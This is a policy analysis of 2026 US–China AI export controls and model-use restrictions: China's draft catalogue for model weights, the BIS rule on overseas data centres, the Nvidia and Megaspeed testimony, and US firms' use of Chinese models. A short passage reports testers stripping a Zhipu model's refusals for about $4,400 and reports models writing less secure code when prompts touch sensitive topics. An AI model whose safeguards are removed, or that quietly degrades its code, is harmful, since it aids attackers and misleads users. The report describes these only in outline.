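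The effect of the licensing requirement depends on whether licences stay automatic. A government can stop weights from spreading only before they are released, and under the draft MOFCOM would be notified of every major release at that stage. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is not stopping the release of models but is making clear that it can.

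Thorbecke is right about the power, and MOFCOM could use it without much warning. It would only have to stop treating one kind of application as automatic, without adding anything to the catalogue. Before October, officials who wanted to stop a release had to pressure the company informally. That may have been enough for a single start-up, but a standing procedure also works for developers that officials have never met.

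Using the controls would still hurt China's AI industry. Developers who had built products on Chinese model weights couldn't be sure of getting the next version, and many would start looking for a replacement the first time MOFCOM refused a licence. Thorbecke points out that such a cut-off could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese industry.

### Online use, overseas servers and takeovers

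MOFCOM's test for everything except open release is whether restricted technology leaves China. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, explains this as the difference between exporting a technology and exporting a product. By this reasoning, the answers a foreign customer gets through an API are products. The US Commerce Department had taken nearly the opposite position in June, when it treated foreigners' online use of Claude Fable 5 as an export.

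The spokesperson's answers and Rong's article together give the following picture of how the rules would apply to a restricted model once the catalogue is in force:

| Route | Treatment |
|---|---|
| API access, apps, websites and online software | Not a technology export |
| A lightweight version running on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Publishing the weights | Automatic licence |
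| Putting the weights on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installing unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Selling or licensing unpublished technology to a foreigner | Ordinary licence |
| A foreign buyer taking control of the technology's owner | Counts as an export |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also singles out overseas deployment. Such deployment matters most to customers who want a closed model but won't send their data to China. A bank in Jakarta that wanted to run ERNIE 5.0 on its own machines would have to wait for Baidu to get a licence, but it could download Kimi K3 without waiting. If ordinary licences are slow, the draft may encourage Chinese companies to publish models that they would otherwise have sold privately.

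A company that serves foreign customers from data centres abroad has to move the weights there first, which counts as an export even though the customers' API access does not. MOFCOM has made this easy for developers with their own overseas cloud, such as Alibaba. The spokesperson gave the developer's own cloud as one example of a setting where the risk is "relatively controllable". It is unclear whether rented foreign computing power, which Tencent has used through a Japanese provider, also qualifies. This matters to start-ups that have no overseas cloud of their own.

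It is harder to say whether the controls would cover a model trained abroad. If a Shanghai company trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, the weights are created there and reach foreign customers without crossing the Chinese border. But the company's engineers and code came from China, so MOFCOM could say that the technology behind the weights had left China. Automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources might cover some of these projects, but a company that only rents chips is not clearly doing joint research.

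The spokesperson mentioned only restricted models when exempting API access, and did not say whether prohibited ones, such as a model trained on core data, are also exempt. By the logic of the test, using a prohibited model online would not move the technology either. But MOFCOM seems very unlikely to let foreigners query a model trained on state secrets just because the weights stayed in Beijing.

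A foreign takeover can count as an "export" even if nothing leaves China. Companies already have to register when the owner or actual controller of a listed Chinese technology becomes a foreign entity. If an American company bought a Hangzhou start-up that owned such technology, the purchase would count even if every engineer and server stayed in place.

That closes the route Manus had taken. According to Rong, researchers at Fudan University compared this route to taking a bath, since a company develops its technology in China, washes off its Chinese identity in Singapore and then sells itself to a large American company. Moving a start-up's parent company to Singapore would presumably also need registration if the technology's owner became a Singaporean entity. July's regulation on outbound investment governs what companies and their founders do. Rong describes the catalogue, which defines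 the technologies that are too important to let go, as its companion.

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, expects Chinese AI companies that expand overseas to face more clearly defined restrictions (*China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026). Clearer rules have some value for a founder planning such a move, even if they are stricter, because the decision against Manus came without reasons.

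### How companies shaped the draft

The draft's treatment of chips, like its treatment of weights, is milder than the summer's press reports suggested. Officials had also asked in July about stopping foreign manufacturers from making advanced Chinese-designed chips, but under the draft, a Chinese company that sends a chip design abroad for manufacture would get an automatic licence. China's own factories cannot make enough advanced chips, so a ban would have hurt Huawei far more than TSMC.

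According to Yuyuan Tantian, the ministry began work on the draft in the first half of 2026, before the July news reports, and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part, said the technical thresholds for some AI entries had changed repeatedly since a first version several months earlier, to keep up with the industry. It also reported that the published text included many of the companies' concerns and suggestions.

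The draft supports the lawyers' account, although state media have an obvious interest in describing the process as friendly. It makes the concessions that AI companies would have asked for. Developers keep their API revenue and open releases, chip designers keep their foreign factories, and cloud companies can continue building data centres abroad. The ministries reserved strict treatment for sensitive data, malware and government systems, which few of these companies hoped to export.

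Yuyuan Tantian also says the government hopes to identify and stop individual transfers that endanger national security, including those disguised as ordinary business cooperation. In the longer run, Yuyuan Tantian hopes that other countries will adopt or recognise China's technical standards, giving Beijing more say in international rules. Registration may already be enough for the first aim. For the second, other governments could not use thresholds based on a world ranking without an agreed way of ranking models.

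Foreign companies have less information to plan with. China Briefing, a publisher of business advice, warns in *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) that the proposals could affect their access to key technologies in all three fields. In AI, the effect should be smallest for companies that use models through an API or have already downloaded them. Companies have the most to lose if they want to run a Chinese supplier's closed model on their own servers, get an exclusive licence from the supplier, or buy the supplier.

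### The first registrations and the final list

Yuyuan Tantian reported that by 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and the Shanghai-based model developer MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. These are the first known cases under the new duty. Yuyuan Tantian did not identify the technologies or the foreign licensees, or say which company did what.

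Two successful registrations reported by a state-linked account are limited evidence, because the same account would be unlikely to report a refusal. They do show that the system worked within days, that MOFCOM was willing to let a leading developer publish a model under it, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax took the duty seriously even though the announcement mentions no penalty.

An exporter registering an open release has to name the recipient, the destination and the expected price, even though anyone in the world can download published weights for free. MOFCOM presumably accepts some general answer. The two Dacheng lawyers said companies next wanted clearer guidance on how to comply. Companies need such guidance for open releases, and would also benefit from knowing which ranking decides the global top ten and whether the 10^26 operations include trial-and-error training after the main run.

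Comments closed on 15 November, and the announcement sets no date for the final catalogue. MOFCOM published its December 2023 revision, which covered rare-earth processing among other things, almost eleven months after comments closed. A smaller revision in July 2025, mainly on battery materials, took five and a half months. At a similar pace, the AI entries would become law between about May and October 2027. The ministries could move faster, as they did in the 2020 revision that affected ByteDance, but they have less reason to hurry this time because the registration duty lasts until the new catalogue takes effect.

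## The US rule on overseas data centres, November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on advanced chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, when the government published it in the Federal Register. A supplier now needs a licence to provide such chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that offers large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Congress had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act, whose supporters argue that BIS needs a new law to control rentals of computing power. BIS tried to restrict these rentals under existing law by regulating the supply of chips instead of remote access to them.

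### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

BIS wanted to control Chinese technology companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. A report by Moolenaar's committee, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that these companies train their most advanced models on such chips abroad and use domestic chips mostly for running finished models. Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. ByteDance reportedly deployed about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips in Malaysia through a provider called Aolani Cloud.

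The Malaysian project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times as much as all the hardware Aolani reportedly had before. A provider that expands this much to serve one customer is more like a purchasing agent than an ordinary cloud company.

These cases come from press reports, and the committee was arguing for tighter controls, so they are better evidence that very large rentals exist than of how many there are. IAPS estimates that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. ByteDance's B200s would make up about 12 per cent of that total, and together with Tencent's rental about a sixth. Either there are many other large rentals that the public knows little about, or the estimate is too high.

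### What the rule requires

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country when the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go to certain data centres. The requirement applies to data centres that each provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to or for companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is BIS's list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

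The rule covers data centres in any foreign country that serve customers based in the embargoed countries. A data centre in Norway, for example, would need a licence for chips to serve ByteDance, whose headquarters are in Beijing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the rule as covering data centres located in the embargoed countries.

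Under the Export Administration Regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule still applies when a customer rents through an intermediary, because it covers both direct and indirect access to computing power.

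Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains several other features:

- **Linked data centres:** The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider can't avoid the rule by dividing one cluster between two connected buildings.
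- **Later changes of use:** A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it starts providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold. This applies even if the chips' present owner had no part in the original sale.
- **Chips inside other products:** The EAR normally ignore small amounts of controlled American content in foreign-made goods. BIS has removed that exception here, so installing a chip in a foreign-made server does not free it from the rule.

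Data centres that provided this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, with no presumption that it will refuse them.

It is unclear whether a provider must count all its Chinese customers together toward the threshold. BIS's explanation refers to "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster suggests that providers with several sites consider separating the computing that serves customers from the embargoed countries, which would make most sense if the threshold applied to those customers combined. The firm also recommends that the industry comment to BIS on the threshold and on how customers are added together.

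BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it does not think they pose the same threat. This could matter a great deal for ByteDance, since TikTok depends on such a system. Because the same chips can also train language models, a provider would need to know what its customer was running as well as who the customer was, and keep checking, to apply the exemption properly.

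### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. If a chip handles several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result. BIS excludes the extra speed that chips can gain by skipping zeros, which manufacturers often include in advertised speeds.

An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a B200 about 2,250 trillion:

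H200: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 TPP

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it provides Chinese companies with about 760 H200s or 334 B200s. The B200s would fit into 42 standard servers of eight chips each.

The usefulness of such a cluster would depend on the model being trained. If it sustained 40 per cent of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, it would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, the 3.3 × 10^24 operations estimated for DeepSeek R1's underlying model would take around four months. Kimi K3, at a rough estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 operations, would take 19 months. A training run of 10^26 operations, which the largest American runs have probably passed, would take more than ten years.

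Developers want to finish training in months, so they use far larger clusters. DeepSeek says it trained R1's underlying model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same processing power.

| Cluster | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's threshold | 334 B200s | 12 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek's for R1's underlying model | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
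| Enough for 10^26 operations in 100 days | 12,900 B200s | 460 million | 39 |
| Tencent's reported rental (if all B200s) | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance's reported Malaysian cluster | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

The threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model quickly, but high enough to exempt most ordinary business customers. A Chinese manufacturer could rent a few dozen B200s to adapt an open-weight model without anyone applying for a licence. The low threshold makes sense because developers also need computing power for experiments, later rounds of training and running finished models.

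However, TPP measures speed rather than total work. On its face, the rule covers a Chinese company that rents 1,000 B200s for a day but not one that rents 300 for a year, although the second company gets about 110 times as much computing.

### Controlling the chip through its use

BIS has long required licences for items that the buyer will use for certain purposes, such as developing nuclear weapons. Section 744.24 adds another purpose, renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The licence requirement applies to supplying the chip to Aolani, so BIS does not have to show that an engineer in Beijing "exports" the chip by logging in to it.

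Commerce's legal position is therefore much stronger than in June, when it had to treat online access to Claude Fable 5 as an export. BIS can also largely keep its old opinions that providing computing power is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule materially narrows the exception those opinions created but does not entirely overturn them.

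How well BIS avoids the question of remote access depends on when the data centre got its chips and whom it was serving. A new shipment is the easiest case. If Nvidia or a server maker sends chips to Malaysia knowing that ByteDance will use them, the shipment is plainly an export or re-export, so BIS can require a licence.

Chips already in Malaysia are a harder case when their owner takes on its first Chinese customer. The chips stay in the same place and under the same ownership, but ECRA defines an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use within the same foreign country, so BIS can treat the new rental as a transfer. A provider might argue that its use hasn't changed because it was already renting out computing. BIS has the better argument now that it has defined this kind of rental as a separate use, though the only practical difference is who has remote access.

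Existing rentals are the hardest to bring under the rule. If a data centre has served ByteDance since it opened, there may be no new shipment or change of use on which to base a licence requirement. BIS tells such data centres to get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests a threat to cut off later supplies rather than to prosecute the provider for continuing the rental. The threat should still work on a provider that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but one that is content to keep running its present chips has less to lose. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of past rentals significant but "contestable".

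The rule apparently leaves out data centres in the United States too, because moving chips from Texas to Virginia is neither an export nor an in-country transfer, which takes place within a foreign country. The House Select Committee had recommended controlling the use of exported chips and separately restricting cloud providers in the United States. BIS adopted only something close to the first. The House's Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for rentals of chips in the United States as well, and for old rentals abroad without having to establish that a transfer had occurred.

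The November rule is in one respect broader than the Senate's version of that bill, which covers only the rental of bare infrastructure. The rule's phrase "direct or indirect access" to computing power seems to include a managed service on which a Chinese company trains its model. It is less clear whether heavy API use of someone else's model would count.

### Five countries and American companies

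BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. It says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips may end up with unauthorised users or in other countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

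Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if certain reports are filed. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can thus bring B200s into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so the American company still needs a licence if its Malaysian data centre serves ByteDance above the threshold.

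The two requirements work best together. A supplier can miss a hidden Chinese customer, but under the country rule BIS can examine a Malaysian provider's order before the chips leave. Outside the five listed countries, BIS depends more on the supplier to identify Chinese customers. Japan is not listed, so the new rule would normally cover Datasection, the Japanese company that provides Tencent's chips, only because its customer is Chinese.

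When a manufacturer such as TSMC makes an advanced chip for an outside designer, BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. The new rule also leaves fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence. The House Select Committee reported that TSMC had made nearly three million pieces of a Huawei AI processor for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which ordered them as its own.

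### The end of the control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, listed model weights under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The rule's repeal changed little in practice, but it removed this listing and with it the only American definition of a frontier model for export purposes.

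An American developer that wants to run its best model in Malaysia must consider whether it may bring in the chips, but no listing requires a licence for the model's weights. A Chinese company that trains a model there doesn't need an American licence under that entry to send the weights home either. BIS is relying on its control of the chips to limit who can produce a frontier model.

The new system depends on the foreign direct product rule, which BIS kept from the old one. The rule brings some foreign-made goods under the EAR and, as Morrison Foerster point out, still applies worldwide to advanced chips. Without it, BIS would have trouble controlling an Nvidia chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia.

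### Megaspeed and the December testimony

The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it of also sending chips to China. The rentals were generally lawful before 19 November, but sending chips to China would break export controls that have existed for years. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, linked the new rule to the rentals.

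Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, and the Justice Department later took over the lead in a criminal investigation. As of 1 December, public records did not establish that Megaspeed had illegally diverted chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026).

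Reports from these weeks differ on whether Jensen Huang was Nvidia's chief executive. He resigned in the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, so articles from 16 November call him the former chief executive. He was back in the job by the time he testified. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) refers to his "reinstatement", and The Star's *Nvidia CEO back on Capitol Hill as company's top lawyer is grilled* (2026) calls him chief executive.

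Huang answered questions from House members under oath on 1 December. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026) cites an earlier written statement in which Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. Both statements can be true if other companies diverted the chips. At a public Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled.

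*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang defended Nvidia by saying it didn't know, and that a Republican senator demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company. The question of what a supplier knew could come up often under section 744.24, because a supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of how a data centre will use the chips.

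Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, gave House members more reason for concern in a closed interview on 2 December. Meeks said that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, but that Teter said it wasn't really him. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said the company probably had the controls of a maker of video game chips (*WRAPUP 8-Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls*, 2026). These are lawmakers' accounts, though they come from both parties. If they are right, BIS has given much of the checking to an industry whose most important company had nobody clearly responsible for export compliance.

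The testimony did not establish how many chips had reached China, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) describes the scale as still unknown, so it is hard to predict how much the new rule will reduce Chinese computing power. A company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia may try to smuggle others into China, where American inspectors have much less chance of finding them.

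### Objections to the rule

Chinese companies could try to stay below the threshold by renting from many separate providers. Forty unlinked data centres with 300 B200s each would give ByteDance 12,000 chips without passing the limit at any of them. This would work well for running a finished model for millions of users, since each site can answer requests on its own. Training one large model this way would be harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites closely enough might make them linked data centres. The rule will therefore probably restrict training more effectively than use, although BIS says it wants to prevent both.

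Another difficulty is that the rule covers overseas rentals of H200s even though Washington allows some sales of the same chip to China. The House Select Committee cites reports that more than 400,000 could reach leading Chinese AI companies, over 500 times the rule's threshold of 760. But those sales also need licences and come with conditions, and the best-known rentals involve Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies cannot buy. Leaving those rentals alone would have undermined the ban on Blackwell sales. Tang and Tran describe remote access as a "path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around controls on physical chips.

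Cloud companies in Southeast Asia have a stronger complaint about the exemption for American firms. A Malaysian provider with no Chinese customers has to wait for a licence that its American competitor doesn't need. It is reasonable for BIS to treat the two differently, because it can more easily inspect and punish a company based in the United States. But BIS could reduce the disadvantage by quickly approving providers without Chinese customers, or by exempting those that accept the same reporting duties.

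How the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen this happen before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused Commerce of being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce used its authority under ECRA to issue the rule without first asking for comments, but companies can propose changes until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing rentals need a licence.

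The day after the rule came out, China's MOFCOM warned of countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Trump had left for Asia on 16 November, expecting to meet President Xi for the third time that year. Because BIS will decide applications case by case, the administration can approve more rentals if relations improve, or refuse them if relations worsen, without changing the rule. That flexibility is useful in negotiations, but it means a data-centre operator in Malaysia cannot tell a Chinese customer whether its chips will still be available in March.

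## Limits on using the other country's models at home

Governments and companies can also refuse to use the other country's AI products. American federal agencies now have to remove DeepSeek's products, but American companies can still use Chinese models and have been using them more. In China, few people can buy the best American models directly because the developers won't sell to them, so a market in resold access has developed.

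### How much American companies use Chinese models

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers use competing AI models through one account and counts the tokens each model processes. The table combines figures that Quartz (2026) took from CNBC with a later figure from eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

| Period | Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter |
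|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% |
| Average over the year before February 2026 | 11% |
| Every week from 8 February to early July 2026 | Over 30%, with a peak of 46% |
| Early August 2026 | About 60% |

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though. A company that has settled on one model has little reason to use a marketplace and will usually buy from the developer or a large cloud provider. OpenRouter suits developers who compare models and switch when a cheaper one appears, so its customers were likely to adopt Chinese models early. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* distinguishes such marketplaces from public gateways and from the systems that large companies run behind their own firewalls to route requests among models. OpenRouter's figures cover neither of these, nor companies that download a Chinese model and run it on their own machines, so they could understate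 Chinese models' share of the whole market as well as overstate it.

Chinese models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If every other token on OpenRouter cost as much as one from those top models, Chinese models would have earned only 8 to 25 per cent of the money in the week when they processed 46 per cent of the tokens. The true share was probably higher, because some of the other tokens came from cheaper American models, but American developers clearly lost much less revenue than usage.

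OpenRouter's worldwide totals show the same trend, but they include customers in every country. In February the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in global usage for the first time. MiniMax's M2.5 led with about 1.7 trillion tokens in a week, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 997 billion. In October the three most-used models were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

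Download counts include models that companies run themselves. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the year to November 2026. But downloads don't measure how much a model is used. An automated test that fetches the same file every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that serves millions of customers from one copy may add only one.

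### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The download figure comes from an investigation by two House committees, which also obtained documents from three companies that use Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published their report on 20 November 2026.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The Taiwanese site Yam News reported that Airbnb had said earlier that the great majority of its AI used American models. Both accounts can be true, because a company can use American models for most of its AI tools and still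 run one of the busiest on Qwen.

DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is low, so all 25 could cost as little as $125,000 in total. DoorDash estimated that one model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months to replace, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

Anysphere, which makes the popular programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Programmers who chose Cursor as an American product could have been using a Chinese model without knowing it.

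Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer, so Chinese companies' sales figures would not include any of their use of Chinese models.

### What the House chairmen want to bar

Garbarino and Moolenaar recommend barring Chinese-developed models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow process for waivers, from federal systems and federal contract work. They also want buyers to receive an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product. They do not propose a general ban on private use, so Airbnb could keep using Qwen for customer service.

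In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026), the chairmen rely mainly on an analogy with Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought the two companies' network equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that Chinese models are spreading in the same way. They expect the models to be harder to trace because anyone can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product, while network equipment stays where it is installed.

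Composer 2 is good evidence that models are hard to trace. The evidence that they are hard to replace is weaker, because DoorDash's longest estimate was six months, for one system. Huawei might have been able to reach the networks that used its equipment, whereas a company that runs Qwen on American servers sends nothing to Alibaba. The committees accept that running the model this way substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

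The chairmen's other main concern is hacking. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release. Testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the share of dangerous requests that Zhipu's model refused from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. The chairmen also point to South Korea, where attackers broke into several large banks in September and October, reportedly with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

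These are serious risks, but keeping Chinese models out of federal contracts would do little about them. A criminal can download Zhipu's weights whether or not an American contractor may use them. The chairmen also want the federal government to support American open-weight models, including by providing computing power, and an attacker could strip the safeguards from those too.

The proposed bans are better suited to the risk of hidden flaws. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A contractor writing software for a federal agency might well mention such topics in a prompt, and the agency might not notice the resulting weakness for years.

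The chairmen also warn that Chinese developers will exploit American companies' dependence on their models. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing could stop approving open releases under its draft export list. A company can keep running a model it has already downloaded under the old licence, but it risks losing access to the next version. That would matter more to a company such as Anysphere, whose product competes on quality, than to one that uses a model to summarise support calls.

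### Price and control

Companies are drawn to open models partly by price, but also because they can adapt the models to their own data and keep them if the developer changes the terms. Fable 5's American users did not have that assurance in June.

None of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment on the report, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). But their statements to the committees amount to a defence: Airbnb runs its Qwen models on American servers, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, and DoorDash said it could switch away from Chinese models almost immediately in most cases. Mark Montgomery of the think tank FDD was unconvinced and told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to cut costs.

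*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) reports that the committees examined whether American organisations had to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The chairmen found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

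That finding supports the companies more than it supports the chairmen. If Washington restricted Chinese models before better American ones existed, many users would have to pay several times as much or accept a weaker model. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who make the same point about costs. Chinese state media have an interest in making this argument, but OpenRouter's prices support it.

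### Federal and state bans

The main binding federal ban covers only DeepSeek. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying the company's products and to remove those they already had. The order became public only in October. DHS issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and it allows agencies to request exceptions and does not apply to national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The department's reasons were data protection and the risk of malware, according to Woollacott's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

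The order also covers other companies' products if they were "developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency can easily block DeepSeek's website, but it may not know that a vendor's chatbot with a different name was built on DeepSeek's weights. The chairmen's bill of materials would help agencies identify such products.

The standard contract clause for such orders bars contractors from supplying a prohibited product or using one to perform the contract, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, which was discussing an earlier order against another company. If the clause applies to DeepSeek in the same way, a software firm could not use DeepSeek's model to write code for a civilian agency but could use it for a private client. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the order does not affect private computers or personal use.

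The DeepSeek order does not cover Qwen, Kimi or Zhipu's GLM models. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would ban AI from all foreign adversaries in federal systems, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to Newsday. Congress had not passed the bill when Moolenaar welcomed the order in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

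Some states acted much earlier. By February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek on government devices, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had proposed bans that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). One governor's order also barred anyone from using DeepSeek over state wireless networks. These rules apply to government equipment and networks, so they hardly affect the private companies that account for the growth on OpenRouter.

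The Trump administration has considered putting pressure on private companies but has avoided a ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials were discussing procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings in July, and that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List. A listing probably would not block American access to their technology, although the article suggests that it effectively would. The list restricts what Americans may export to a company, and American users kept adopting Zhipu's models even though Zhipu is on it.

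In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder plan, which would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). It was unclear whether the plan would go ahead. Disclosure would at least improve the data on the use of Chinese models, though a company might not know that a product it buys contains one.

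### American models in China

American developers had cut off most legitimate access to their models in China before the disputes of 2026. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies more than 50 per cent owned by businesses based in China, even if they operate elsewhere, such as in Singapore.

Resellers still supply much of this market through proxy services known as "transfer stations", which hold accounts with American providers and pass on requests from customers in China. In May 2026 Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, documented services that advertised openly on the shopping site Taobao and sold access to Anthropic's Claude models for as little as a tenth of the official price. According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, some resellers keep their prices low by registering accounts in bulk to collect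 free credits or by splitting one subscription among dozens of users, and others use stolen credit card data.

In June, China's Ministry of State Security warned that these services might encrypt traffic poorly, keep users' data or secretly substitute a different model for the one advertised. All three risks are plausible. A reseller can read everything that passes through its servers, including a company's source code, and a reseller that charges a tenth of the normal price has an incentive to use a cheaper model.

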